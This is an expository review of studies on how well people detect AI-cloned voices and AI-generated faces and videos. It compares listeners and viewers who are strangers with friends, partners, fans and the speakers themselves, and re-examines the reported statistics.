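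Even those counts probably exaggerate the effect. When the syllables did not match, which should destroy the illusion, 13 people still agreed with the first statement and 23 with the second. When people heard their real voice, 30 called it modified, the same number as for the stranger's voice when the syllables matched. Some participants evidently agreed with such statements rather easily. The group was also not typical, because the researchers had advertised to students of art, theater and music to find people prone to unusual perceptions.

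Pitch again gave a clearer result than the questionnaire. With matching syllables, the average rose from about 185 to 200 hertz, or 1.3 semitones, toward the stranger's higher voice. With mismatched syllables it rose by only 2 hertz. (In the mismatched condition people were also pronouncing a different syllable, so the two conditions are not perfectly comparable.)

People in the robot experiment did not recognize a voice copied from their own, but it replied from across a table, as someone else's voice normally would. In the rubber voice experiments, some people partly accepted an unrelated voice as their own when it spoke at exactly the same time as they did, which normally only one's own voice does. When people have no reason to doubt these cues, they seem to rely on them more than on the details of the sound.

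Asking people directly removes much of this influence, but they may still be no better at judging clones of their own voices than clones of other people's. In *When voices can be cloned*, a review of research relevant to singers, Niu, Qi and Li (2026) describe a study whose participants were no better at detecting clones of their own voices than clones of a friend's.

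## Clones of friends, lecturers and online creators

Unlike the voice's owner, friends have only ever heard the voice through the air, as a microphone records it, so an accurate clone should not sound odd to them. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) compared how friends and strangers respond to clones. They recorded pairs of adults who knew each other and cloned every voice. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people who knew none of the speakers also rated the voices.

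People who knew a speaker's voice rated its clone as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recording, or at best about equal. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. Both groups judged the same speakers, so poor cloning alone can't explain why their ratings went in opposite directions. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning systems smooth out individual accents and styles, making voices closer to what most people like. Strangers would then hear a slightly more agreeable voice, while friends would notice that some of its individuality was missing. In an experiment by Lavan and colleagues, strangers also rated clones as more dominant than real voices and no less trustworthy.

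As in VoiceMorph, the ratings don't show whether listeners can detect a clone. A friend who finds Anna's clone untrustworthy may only think that she sounds cold that day. Participants gave higher ratings on all four scales to clones that they thought sounded more like the original speaker, which is some evidence that they were objecting to inaccuracies. But people who like a clip may also overestimate its likeness to the speaker.

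### How well people know a familiar voice

Friends and relatives would probably notice errors in a clone. In *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan tested people on the voices of their romantic partners. The 16 couples had been together for at least six months and talked for about 35 hours a week on average. Each person first spent a few minutes learning a stranger's voice. They then heard "um", "mm" and similar sounds, each lasting about 0.6 seconds, and chose whether the speaker was their partner, the stranger or a third person whose voice they had barely heard.

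Participants recognized their partner's voice 91% of the time and the newly learned voice 64% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. They rarely mistook anyone else for their partner. A control group of strangers learned both voices and found them about equally easy, so the partners' voices were not simply more distinctive.

In another task, which comes closer to cloning, the researchers made recorded speakers sound more masculine or feminine by shifting the pitch by two or four semitones and changing the apparent length of the throat and mouth. Recognition of the partner's voice fell with each increase in alteration, from about 99% to as low as 59%. Recognition of the newly learned voice changed much less, partly because it was worse to begin with. So people who know a voice well seem to notice when its acoustics are wrong, and become less willing to accept it as their partner's. But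 they still accepted the most heavily altered versions more often than not, and a decent clone probably differs less from the original than a voice shifted by four semitones.

A brain-imaging study suggests what knowing a familiar voice might involve. In *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) scanned 26 people while they listened to unscripted speech from a friend or partner, from a voice they had learned in the laboratory and from a new voice. Participants identified the friend or partner 99% of the time and the other two voices about 86% of the time. The researchers compared the patterns of brain activity that different clips of each voice produced. The patterns varied most between clips of the friend or partner, even after the researchers allowed for acoustic differences. They had expected these patterns to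 be the most similar, with the brain representing every clip as the same person.

Kanber and colleagues conclude that the brain represents a familiar voice in finer detail than a less familiar one. That detail might well help a listener notice when a clone stresses the wrong word, but this is a guess because the experiment used no clones. The varied patterns of brain activity may also reflect what people think about when they hear a friend, such as the friend's mood or face.

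Knowing a voice also means knowing how much it varies, which could make a clone harder to detect. In *Sorting Through the Impact of Familiarity when Processing Vocal Identity*, people who knew the speakers were better at telling similar voices apart and at grouping different clips of one speaker together. Strangers often mistake two clips of the same person for two people. Friends have heard a person sound hoarse, bored, shout and talk to a toddler, so they may mistake an odd-sounding clone for the real person.

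Knowing a speaker may help people recognize emotion in a clone of that speaker's voice. In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a student perform sentences in four emotions, then used software to convert the performances into the voice of someone their 17 listeners knew. The listeners recognized happiness more often in this clone than in a stranger's. The researchers think that familiarity with the speaker compensated for the imperfect synthesis. However, they used only one familiar speaker and found no such benefit for sadness, anger or fear.

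### A professor's clone and the figure of 37%

The most striking evidence against a familiarity advantage comes from an experiment with a clone of a professor whose voice the participants knew. They recognized the clone in only 37% of cases, according to a review of earlier listening studies by Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* Since guessing would give 50%, knowing the professor seems to have made them less accurate.

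The original experiment gives a different picture. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, trained a speech model on about three hours of a professor's lectures at a German university. They then played ten real recordings and 11 clones to 102 people, who could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea". More than half of the listeners, 52 people, came from a general group in which about two-thirds did not know the professor's voice at all. Results for the four groups differed widely:

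| Listeners | Number of people | Clones the group caught | Real recordings the group accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the professor in person | 14 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Faculty members and colleagues | 17 | 3 of 11 | 5 of 10 |
| Everyone else | 52 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

These are counts of clips that each group judged correctly by majority vote. The published percentages seem to come from the same counts, since six clones out of 11 is 55%, three is 27%, and the average across all four groups, weighted by size, is 37%. If so, 37% is the average share of clones that a group identified as fake by majority vote, not the share of listeners who could spot the clone or the share of correct answers. A clone that nearly half of a group called fake would count as a complete miss. The researchers also ignored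 "no idea", which made up 14% of the answers, and gave "rather fake" and "rather real" half weight.

The students did better than everyone else, and those who knew the professor in person did best, as expected if familiarity helps. But the difference between the two groups of students is only one clone and one recording. The larger gap between the students and the general group could have other causes. The students were young and worked with computers, and Barnekow and colleagues suspect that the students were more motivated and that some listeners ignored the request to play each clip only once.

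The colleagues' results are hard to explain if familiarity helps. They had presumably talked to the professor for years, yet as a group they caught only three clones. They were older, with ages up to 64, so their hearing may have been worse. The clone may also have copied his lecturing voice, which students heard regularly and colleagues perhaps hardly ever did. Listeners can be familiar with only some uses of a person's voice. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which listeners had to match speakers across vowels and laughter. Those who knew the voices did poorly, though better than strangers, who performed at chance. Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan identify the familiar listeners as students hearing their lecturers, whose laughter they may not have known well.

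Sound quality probably misled listeners too. Barnekow and colleagues degraded the studio recordings with noise, echo and changes in tone to stop them from standing out. Some participants said they had relied on such features because they could hear no difference in the melody of the speech. A listener who took echo as a sign of synthetic speech would have rejected genuine recordings. This may be why the general group was wrong about most of the real clips as well as most of the clones.

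### Famous voices

Two other experiments compared well-known voices with unknown ones and reached opposite conclusions. Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, played pairs of clips to 200 Americans and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered with a firm "no" half of the time for unknown voices and 80% of the time for Donald Trump and Michelle Obama. People still answered "no" only half of the time after first hearing a new speaker for between 30 seconds and two minutes.

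When both clips were real and came from the same famous person, only 7% of answers were "no", so general suspicion doesn't explain the result for the famous voices. The quality of the clones might explain it. The researchers made them from 30 seconds of speech with an early system, which may have copied two very distinctive public speakers less well than the ordinary readers who supplied the other voices. Playing the same clones to people who had never heard Trump or Obama would have tested this, but such people are hard to find in the United States.

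López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, asked 28 Spanish speakers whether clips were natural or artificial. The clips included interviews with ten Spanish celebrities and clones of their voices saying the same words, each about ten seconds long. Listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they said they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they said they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce.

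The experiment produced only about 550 answers for the Spanish interviews, too few to rule out a useful advantage for known voices. Even if the answers had been split evenly between known and unknown voices, the margin of error on the difference would have been at least seven percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a true advantage of nearly ten points.

The question about familiarity may also have hidden part of any advantage from knowing a voice. Listeners seem to have answered it after hearing each clip, so they might not have recognized a singer from a poor clone. They would then have correctly called the clip artificial but said they didn't know the voice, and some of the easiest clones to detect would have counted as unfamiliar voices. Asking people beforehand which celebrities they knew would have avoided this problem.

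The type of speech mattered much more than familiarity. In the Spanish interviews overall, listeners accepted 77.5% of the real clips and caught 71.1% of the clones (d′ of about 1.3). In Spanish audiobooks, they accepted 62.6% of the real clips and caught 51.4% of the clones (d′ of about 0.4). The researchers think the software could imitate someone reading aloud but was worse at reproducing the hesitations and shifting rhythm of conversation. People who talk to Anna every day mostly know her conversational voice, which cloning systems copy worst.

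### A familiar voice from an unfamiliar face

Some of the researchers behind the robot experiment have since tested the voices of other people listeners knew. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an animated character would take on the personality of the person whose voice it used. Participants first rated the real person from memory. They then watched the character speak the same text twice, once with a clone of that person's voice and once with a clone of an unfamiliar voice, and rated the character each time. If a student rated a lecturer 5 for likability and the character 3, the distance was 2. A smaller distance with the familiar voice would suggest that some of the lecturer's personality had carried over.

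In a pilot study, 17 students heard a character speak for about 14 seconds in a clone of their lecturer's voice. They rated the character's likability and agreeableness closer to the lecturer's when it used the cloned voice than when it used another voice. For likability, the average distance between the ratings was 1.96 with the cloned voice and 2.56 with the other. The researchers found no reliable difference in competence or the other personality traits.

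The larger study used two online content creators and 65 of their followers, who heard about 43 seconds of audio. Followers had to know the creator's real and stage names and have watched or listened to the creator's work in the previous three months. The effects on likability and agreeableness did not replicate. Only extraversion showed the expected change, with the distance falling from 1.19 to 1.02. The researchers tested eight outcomes without correcting for their number, so chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

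Nobody asked the followers whether they recognized the voice or thought it was a clone, yet their written comments on the character with the creator's voice mentioned the resemblance 17 times. The followers often noted a likeness while also pointing out how the voice differed from the original. *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the two studies, adds that no such remarks appeared for the unknown voice. People therefore weren't imagining a resemblance whenever a character spoke.

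These followers made the identity judgment by recognizing whose voice it was, and many came close to the authenticity judgment by noticing that it wasn't quite right. But they had plenty of help. The character on the screen was obviously not the creator, its stiff face drew complaints whichever voice it used, and the followers had just answered a series of questions about the creator. Since there were 17 mentions of the resemblance, at least 48 of the 65 followers didn't write about it, though they may have noticed it.

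Even so, the followers seem to have recognized the creator's cloned voice more often than people in the robot experiment recognized their own, which only five of 50 noticed unprompted. Both experiments used the same cloning model, XTTSv2. The followers probably did better because they had just been thinking about the creator.

The comments also fit the ratings that Rosi and colleagues collected from friends and strangers. Both voices were clones, but followers called the unknown voice comparatively natural or pleasant five times and the creator's only once. These numbers are tiny, and the unknown speaker may have had a nicer voice. But people who know how a creator really sounds can compare the clone with the real voice and be disappointed.

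### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Wenger and colleagues asked about identity, while López-Jareño and colleagues asked about authenticity but treated the earlier 50% and 80% as if they had measured the same thing. A clone can fail by sounding artificial or by sounding like someone else. Strangers can hear a metallic tone or missing breaths, but only people who know the speaker can hear that the vowels are wrong for that person. Familiarity should therefore help most when a clone sounds human but not like the person it copies. It should help little when the clone is obviously artificial, because strangers notice too, or when the likeness is almost perfect, because there is little difference to hear.

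This would explain why familiarity made so little difference for the Spanish celebrities. Listeners who didn't know the voices were already right about three-quarters of the time, so the clones must have had faults that anyone could hear. The early clones of Trump and Obama evidently also didn't sound quite like the real speakers.

Clone quality thus affects overall accuracy and how much, if at all, familiarity helps. The professor's clone came from an older kind of system but was built from three hours of his speech, far more than most newer clones get. López-Jareño and colleagues used a commercial service with one or two minutes of speech per person, made at least three versions of every clip and kept the best. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), even forensic voice examiners had more trouble recognizing ElevenLabs clones as synthetic than clones from an older model, YourTTS, which they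 usually identified correctly. *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, 2025) reports that many clones still lack the natural rise and fall of a speaker's pitch. Friends may therefore be able to hear a difference even when the tone of the voice is right.

The most promising explanation that has not been properly tested is how well the listener knows the speaker. Hearing a celebrity on television or a lecturer once a week is hardly comparable to hearing a partner for 35 hours a week. The strongest evidence that listeners know a voice in fine detail comes from partners and close friends hearing natural speech, while most failures to detect clones come from people who knew the speaker less closely. Partners and close relatives were not asked to sort clones from recordings in any of these experiments, and the results from the professor's colleagues are a reason not to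 assume that they would do well.

Clip length probably matters less. People could identify their partners from a sound barely half a second long, so listeners don't need long clips to decide who is speaking, though they may need them to notice that someone pauses in the wrong places or never quite finishes a sentence. The studies with the lecturer and the creators can't show whether longer clips helped, because the researchers changed the cloning software at the same time.

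A better test would play the same clones to close friends, acquaintances and strangers, and ask each listener separately who was speaking and whether the voice was real. The strangers' answers would show how artificial the clones sounded, and any extra success among the friends would come from knowing the speaker. The test would also need real recordings made when the speaker was tired or had a cold, so that listeners couldn't succeed just by rejecting everything unusual.

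People who know each other make allowances for a voice that sounds odd because of a cold. In another experiment, Wenger and colleagues interviewed 14 computer science students over Zoom with the cameras off. One of the two interviewers spoke only through a clone. All 14 students answered this interviewer's questions, opened a website at the interviewer's request and gave their student ID numbers. Ten of them had heard beforehand that this interviewer was unwell. By the researchers' count, only the other four said afterward that the voice had seemed off.

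Seven of the students knew the cloned interviewer's voice at least slightly, and they behaved no differently from the others. One student admitted that the voice had seemed "pretty weird" but had gone along with it because they trusted both interviewers.

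## Famous faces redrawn by ChatGPT

People who know a voice well may notice small errors in a clone of it, or they may make allowances for them. The same could be true of faces, which look different depending on lighting, camera, haircut and age. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this with ChatGPT and the faces of a hundred celebrities.

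Kramer and colleagues ran four online experiments, each with different participants. In all four, participants judged whether images were authentic, and the researchers named any celebrity shown so that nobody had to identify the face. Participants could take as long as they liked but could not use a phone. The researchers explain in their supplementary materials that very small pictures had made the task even harder, "if not impossible".

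### Faces of people who do not exist

The first experiment used no familiar faces. The researchers took 96 ordinary photographs from Flickr and gave each one to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. They asked it for a picture of an invented adult of the same gender and ethnicity, with the same background and lighting. ChatGPT's pictures were cleaner than many of the photographs, so the researchers adjusted their color, brightness, contrast and blur to match. Each of the 110 participants saw 48 photographs and 48 invented faces, but never both pictures from a matched pair.

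People were right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. According to the researchers' statistical model, they accepted 62% of the photographs and 80% of the synthetic pictures as real. The average d′ was −0.50, where a negative value means that the synthetic pictures looked more real to people than the photographs did.

Participants who saw no difference would have scored about 50%. These participants did reliably worse, so they must have noticed some difference and interpreted it the wrong way round. They also tended to doubt the same photographs as people in an earlier study did, so they weren't answering at random.

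One possible reason is that generated faces tend to look more average, and therefore more familiar, than real ones. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a theory of why synthetic faces fool people. The theory concerns an older kind of image generator, so it may not apply to ChatGPT.

Gray and colleagues also showed invented faces from the generator StyleGAN3 to "super-recognizers", people who score exceptionally well on tests of recognizing and remembering faces. Without training, the super-recognizers identified 41% of the synthetic faces, compared with about 30% for ordinary participants. Five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, improved both groups by similar amounts, so the super-recognizers seem to have been using something other than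 those flaws.

### A hundred celebrities

Redrawing a celebrity should be harder than inventing a face, because the result has to look like both a photograph and a particular person. For their second experiment, Kramer and colleagues collected photographs of 100 internationally famous people, mostly Hollywood actors, and had ChatGPT make a new picture of each one in a different pose against the same background. They replaced the celebrities ChatGPT refused to draw, including Tom Hanks, with others. They cropped every picture to the head and neck and again adjusted the clones to match the photographs.

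The 115 participants each saw 50 photographs and 50 clones. For each picture, they said whether it was a real photo or a computer-generated image of a named celebrity, such as Paul Rudd. They then rated from 1 to 7 how familiar they had been with that celebrity's appearance before the experiment.

Participants were right 52% of the time. The average d′ was 0.10, the same as in Lavan and colleagues' test of cloned voices, and again not reliably different from zero. They judged about 70% of the photographs and 68% of the clones to be real.

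Those averages combine fans with people who barely knew the celebrity. When Kramer and colleagues separated them by familiarity rating, accuracy on real photographs rose from 59% at the lowest rating to 79% at the highest, while accuracy on clones fell from 34% to 29%. Under the model, there is a 96% probability that familiarity reduced accuracy on clones at least slightly.

### More trust and a little more sensitivity

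These percentages seem to show that knowing a celebrity makes people worse at spotting a clone. But response bias affects them too, and d′ shows what happened to sensitivity. With "synthetic" as the target, the hit rate at the lowest familiarity is the 34% of clones that people caught, and the false alarm rate is the 41% of photographs that they doubted:

d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.41) = −0.41 + 0.23 ≈ −0.2

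At the highest familiarity the two rates are 29% and 21%:

d′ = z(0.29) − z(0.21) = −0.55 + 0.81 ≈ 0.25

Familiarity with a face made people slightly better at telling real images from synthetic ones, and it also made them more inclined to answer "real". The criterion C, which is positive when people lean toward "real", rose from about 0.3 to 0.7.

If familiarity had increased only trust, d′ would have stayed at −0.2 and, with C at 0.7, people would have accepted about 72% of the photographs and 78% of the clones. They actually accepted 79% and 71%, so they had also become somewhat better at telling the two apart. Their accuracy improved almost entirely on the photographs, which they doubted less often. For the clones, the extra trust outweighed the extra sensitivity, so people rejected them less often too.

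This illustrative calculation uses group averages, and a d′ calculated for each person could differ. The averages are also uncertain. At the lowest familiarity, the model's 94% intervals are 26% to 42% for clones and 51% to 68% for photographs, so the true d′ there could easily be zero.

Familiar viewers may also have recognized some of the photographs themselves, not just the faces. The photographs came from Google Images, so a fan of Paul Rudd might have seen the same one before, or others from the same event. That would raise accuracy on photographs but have almost no effect on clones, which is roughly what happened. Unpublished photographs would have avoided the problem.

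Another problem may have hidden some of the advantage. ChatGPT's image generator was probably trained on more pictures of the most famous people, so the celebrities viewers knew best may also have had the most accurate clones. Kramer and colleagues suspected this while making the images. Their statistical model allows for some celebrities being harder to judge than others, but that only partly solves the problem.

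### Real photographs for comparison

In everyday life, people who doubt a picture of a celebrity can look up others. The third experiment imitated this by placing each picture between two photographs of the same person that were labelled as real. The 127 participants judged whether the middle picture was real. They were right 58% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.46.

Having extra pictures for comparison made people more accurate but also more suspicious. They caught 56% of the clones, up from 32% in the previous experiment, and accepted only 62% of the photographs, down from 70%.

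Applying the same calculation to both experiments gives the following:

| What people saw | Familiarity | Clones called synthetic | Photographs called synthetic | d′ | C (positive leans toward "real") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | Lowest | 34% | 41% | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| One picture | Highest | 29% | 21% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Picture between two labelled photographs | Lowest | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.0 |
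| Picture between two labelled photographs | Highest | 57% | 31% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Familiarity improved performance by about 0.4 in both experiments, and the two labelled photographs improved it by about as much. People who hardly knew a celebrity did as well with the photographs as the most familiar viewers did without them, and they showed no bias toward answering "real".

It isn't clear how the photographs helped. People may have compared the faces, or they may have learned what a genuine press photograph looks like, with its flash, grain and uneven skin. Showing photographs of a different celebrity at a similar event would have separated these explanations, because people could not have used them to check the face in the middle.

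In the last experiment, 120 people saw the same sets of three pictures without labels. Either all three were real or one was a clone, and participants had to pick the clone or answer that all were real. They were right 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers.

The 25% is a poor baseline because half of the sets contained no clone, so answering "all real" every time would have scored 50%, which is better than the participants did. But they found the clones more often than random guessing would explain. When all three pictures were real, they wrongly picked one about half of the time. Picking at random that often in the other sets would have found the clone about 17% of the time, and they found it 33% of the time.

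Familiarity helped here too. The researchers' model, which gives somewhat lower accuracy overall, predicts that people find the clone in 22% of sets at the lowest familiarity and 31% at the highest. For sets with no clone, the published figures conflict, because the effect per point of familiarity is almost zero but predicted accuracy rises with familiarity from 44% to 55%.

### When the face moves

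People know celebrities from films and interviews, where their faces move, and a still picture leaves out that movement. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the additional clues in videos may explain why some earlier experiments found a larger benefit from familiarity.

The largest recent comparison of stills and videos used strangers' faces. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, had 2,203 students at the University of Florida rate 200 still faces on a scale from fake to real. Another 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking. The researchers also ran two detection programs on the stills and two others on the videos.

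The students were right about 49% of the stills, while the better program was right about 97%. They judged 67% of the real stills and 69% of the synthetic ones to be real, so their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was about zero. On videos, the students were right 63% of the time and the better program 49%. They judged 75% of the real videos and half of the fakes to be real, for a d′ of about 0.7.

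Researcher Brian Cahill says in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* that with videos "there's more stuff for the human brain to pick up on". He may be right, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of movement. The fake stills were invented faces from the generator StyleGAN2, and the researchers had thrown out any with visible flaws. The fake videos were recordings of real volunteers, altered mostly by swapping in another face. People may have found the videos easier to judge because the fakes were worse. Showing other students single frames from the same videos would have separated the effect of movement from the quality of the fakes.

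People's win over the software is even less impressive. The two video programs used methods from 2018 and 2019, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately avoided software trained on the collection that supplied their videos. The better program caught 83% of the fakes only because it called most videos fake, including 86% of the real ones. The study doesn't explain how people reached their answers, but the team is now investigating what people and machines each rely on, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*.

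### Videos of well-known people

In *Conspiracy thinking and social media use*, Nas and de Kleijn (2024) found that familiarity with a celebrity helps people tell real videos from fake ones. They showed 130 people, mostly students, 174 silent clips of 59 celebrities. About a third of the clips were real, and the rest were face swaps from a public collection called Celeb-DF. For each clip, participants said whether it was authentic and whether they knew the celebrity.

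Participants performed better with celebrities they knew. Their scores took account of mistakes on both real and fake clips, so a general increase in trust is unlikely to explain the result. Nas and de Kleijn also cite two earlier studies with the same finding, one of which compared well-known political leaders with unknown people.

Knowing the person may help viewers spot a face swap. Celeb-DF puts one celebrity's face into a video of another, so the hair, build and often the movements are the other celebrity's. A fan could notice the wrong hairline without seeing any fault in the face. ChatGPT redrew the whole head to match the right person, which left fewer such mismatches.

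*You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 people without telling them that the study was about fakes. They watched 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each, including real videos and face swaps. After each clip, they said whether it showed the person the researchers had introduced beforehand, such as Barack Obama. For comparison, the researchers used three actors, whom they introduced in a short video without naming them.

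With famous people, viewers said yes to 90% of the real clips and 32% of the swaps. With the three unnamed actors, they said yes to 72% and 20%. Viewers were more likely to accept a fake of someone famous, but also much more likely to accept the real person. By the usual formula, d′ is about 1.8 for the famous people and 1.4 for the actors. As in the ChatGPT experiments, fame came with a gain of about 0.4 and a stronger tendency to say yes.

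Arisoy and colleagues write that familiarity "offered no protection", which is too strong given these figures. They later describe the effect more accurately as a shift in the direction of people's errors. But only three people served as the less familiar faces, so the difference of 0.4 may depend on who those three were.

The viewers were also answering a question about identity, so, as in VoiceMorph, someone who recognized the face but suspected a fake had no obvious answer. Some of the accepted swaps may have come from such viewers. The same viewers correctly rejected 92% of the genuine videos of people who looked like Obama, Donald Trump or Tom Cruise.

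*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), another study with videos of well-known figures, found that viewers judged real videos more reliably than fakes. It suggests that viewers may have overestimated their ability to judge the videos when they recognized the person.

### From celebrities to friends

None of these experiments used the faces of friends or relatives, which might be harder to fake convincingly than those of celebrities. Most people know Paul Rudd only from pictures, many of them posed, carefully lit and retouched, so a clone that is slightly too smooth looks much like the pictures they have seen. Anna's friends have seen her from every angle, tired, laughing and in bad light, so they have much more to compare a picture with.

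ChatGPT's image generator was probably also trained on thousands of photographs of Paul Rudd and few or none of Anna. It would have to base her likeness on whatever photograph someone supplied and infer the rest. A clone of Anna could therefore be less accurate than a clone of a film star, and her friends would be better able to notice.

However, friends may make allowances for a face as they do for a voice. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew a face well tended to rate all pictures of it as better likenesses. If friendship makes people trust pictures more, as fame does, Anna's friends might be quick to accept real photographs of her but still fail to spot many of the clones.

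Laboratory conditions were also more favorable for spotting synthetic pictures than conditions on a phone. Kramer's participants knew that some of the pictures were synthetic, viewed each one on a decent screen and had no other task. Someone scrolling past a small picture of a friend has no particular reason to ask whether it is real.

The images are also old by the standards of the technology, since ChatGPT made them before Kramer and colleagues submitted their article in August 2025. According to UNSW Sydney's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), once-common flaws such as distorted teeth and glasses that merge into the face have become far rarer as generators have improved. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking studies, likewise found that synthetic images become harder to detect as they become more realistic.

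Better generators can't make fake still pictures of celebrities much harder to detect, because people already did little better than guessing unless they had genuine photographs beside the picture. The risk is greater for private individuals. As generators get better at keeping a likeness from one or two photographs, a private person's clone will contain fewer of the mistakes that only friends could notice.

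## Pictures and videos of one's own face

Familiarity with a celebrity's face helped Kramer and colleagues' participants only a little, but people are more familiar with their own faces. There seems to be no published experiment that asks people to tell real pictures or videos of themselves from AI-made ones. The closest studies, which used edited photographs, avatars and morphs, suggest that people have a slightly wrong idea of how they look. This could lead them to reject an accurate clone or accept a flattering one.

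### Edited photographs and avatars

In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) had 12 people in Australia use an image generator to edit their own photographs, which were about one, five and ten years old. Participants typed the changes they wanted, such as more sunshine, a tidier background or a smile. They then rated how real each result looked compared with the original, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant equally real.

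Changes to faces averaged 2.80, compared with 4.16 for changes to the surroundings. One participant said that altering the face made the photograph feel like "looking at another person". Three Asian participants were uncomfortable when the software gave them broad, white-toothed smiles, and one said, "It doesn't feel like my own smile." A man who asked the software to take his hand out of his pocket found the result convincing at a glance, but then noticed that the hands didn't look quite like his own.

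These ratings don't measure how well people can detect a clone, because the participants had requested every change themselves and knew the original photograph. Some of the faces may also have belonged to other people in the pictures. There were at most 16 ratings of faces, and they varied so much (a standard deviation of 1.47) that the average could easily have come out above 3. The gap between faces and surroundings is harder to attribute to chance.

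These participants also used "real" in an unusual sense. Their few changes to the weather had an average rating of 4.75, which means they judged the added sunshine to be more real than the original sky. Wu and colleagues conclude that people compared the pictures with their memory of the moment rather than with what the camera had recorded. Participants were much less willing to let the software change faces.

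He and colleagues, who sent people encouragement in their own cloned voices, also built a system for making exercise videos. It swaps the face from a participant's headshot onto a model with a body type the participant has chosen. Participants can then watch themselves exercise with excellent form for 30 to 40 seconds. The videos were meant to motivate people, and testing whether they could tell the videos were fake would have made little sense, since anyone would know that the body wasn't theirs.

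Avatars provide a more systematic test of likeness. In an experiment described in *MITHOS* (2024), researchers built computer-graphics versions of 33 people's faces from three photographs each person supplied, then altered the features by different amounts. According to *Avatar Visual Similarity for Social HCI* (2024), which seems to report the same experiment, people found the avatar less like themselves with each increase in alteration. A small alteration did not reliably reduce how much they identified with the avatar, but with the largest one they apparently no longer recognized themselves.

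People can therefore notice that something about their face has changed and still accept the face as their own. The avatars were obviously computer graphics, though, so the experiment could not test whether people would take such a face for a photograph.

### A face known from mirrors

People can see their own faces only indirectly, in mirrors and photographs, as the psychologist Fatima Felisberti points out. Because faces are not symmetrical, the reversed image in a mirror differs from a photograph. Al-Bitar, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of frontal facial images compared with their mirror images*, give the example of a nose whose tip lies three millimeters to the left in a photograph. In the mirror it lies three millimeters to the right, so its positions in the two views are six millimeters apart.

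In *A reflection on faces seen under mirror reversal*, Suchow, McDowell and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate photographs of themselves, some of them flipped to match the mirror. People thought the flipped photographs looked more like them than the ordinary ones, and liked the flipped ones more. The pattern disappeared when they rated photographs of close friends, whom they normally see unflipped.

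The researchers repeated the experiment after several years in which people had spent far more time on video calls. Huang, Suchow and Haberman (2024), in *Continued preference for reversed images of self*, expected that the calls might have made people more used to their unflipped faces, but the 30 participants still preferred the mirrored version. Zoom mirrors a user's own picture by default, so the calls may have given people more exposure to the mirrored face they already knew.

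Huang and colleagues also found that people rated an ordinary photograph of themselves lower after looking at the mirror version for 45 seconds, so a person's sense of how they look can apparently shift that quickly.

The evidence on mirror images is not entirely consistent. Al-Bitar and colleagues showed 198 dental students in Jordan original and flipped versions of their own photographs and asked which was more attractive. For a standard photograph with a neutral expression, 59% chose the original and 35% the flipped version. For a selfie, 31% chose the original and 57% the flipped version. The researchers interpret the selfie result as a preference for the mirror image, but they write that phones store selfies already flipped. If the students' phones did so, flipping the selfie would have restored the view that other people see, and the students would have preferred that view in both photographs.

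The brain may process a person's own face differently in a mirror and in a photograph. Butler, Mattingley and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, recorded electrical activity in the brain and found distinct responses to the two. Someone who recognizes themselves easily in one may therefore not do equally well with the other.

An image generator that starts from an ordinary photograph will normally keep the orientation that other people see, rather than the mirror image Anna is used to. An accurate clone of her face might therefore look slightly wrong to her for a reason unrelated to AI, just as a clone of her voice might sound wrong because it lacks bone-conducted sound. The problem is easier to correct for faces, because researchers could show her every photograph and clone in both orientations and see whether her answers changed.

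### Flattering versions and poor likenesses

People also tend to think they are better looking than they are. In a 2008 experiment, Epley and Whitchurch blended people's faces with attractive ones and asked them to pick out their own. According to *Magic cosmetic fillers*, a study of digital cosmetic enhancement, people were more likely to recognize a more attractive version as their own face, and this tendency was related to their self-worth.

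In *Beyond attractiveness*, Keller and Walker (2019) used two other methods, and both also showed that people lean toward a flattering version of their own face. In one, they altered features that make a face look more attractive, likable, capable or warm, and asked people to recognize themselves. In the other, they laid random visual noise over each person's photograph, which slightly changed its appearance, and asked which version the person recognized themselves in more. Combining the noise patterns that people chose reveals how their idea of their own face differs from the photograph.

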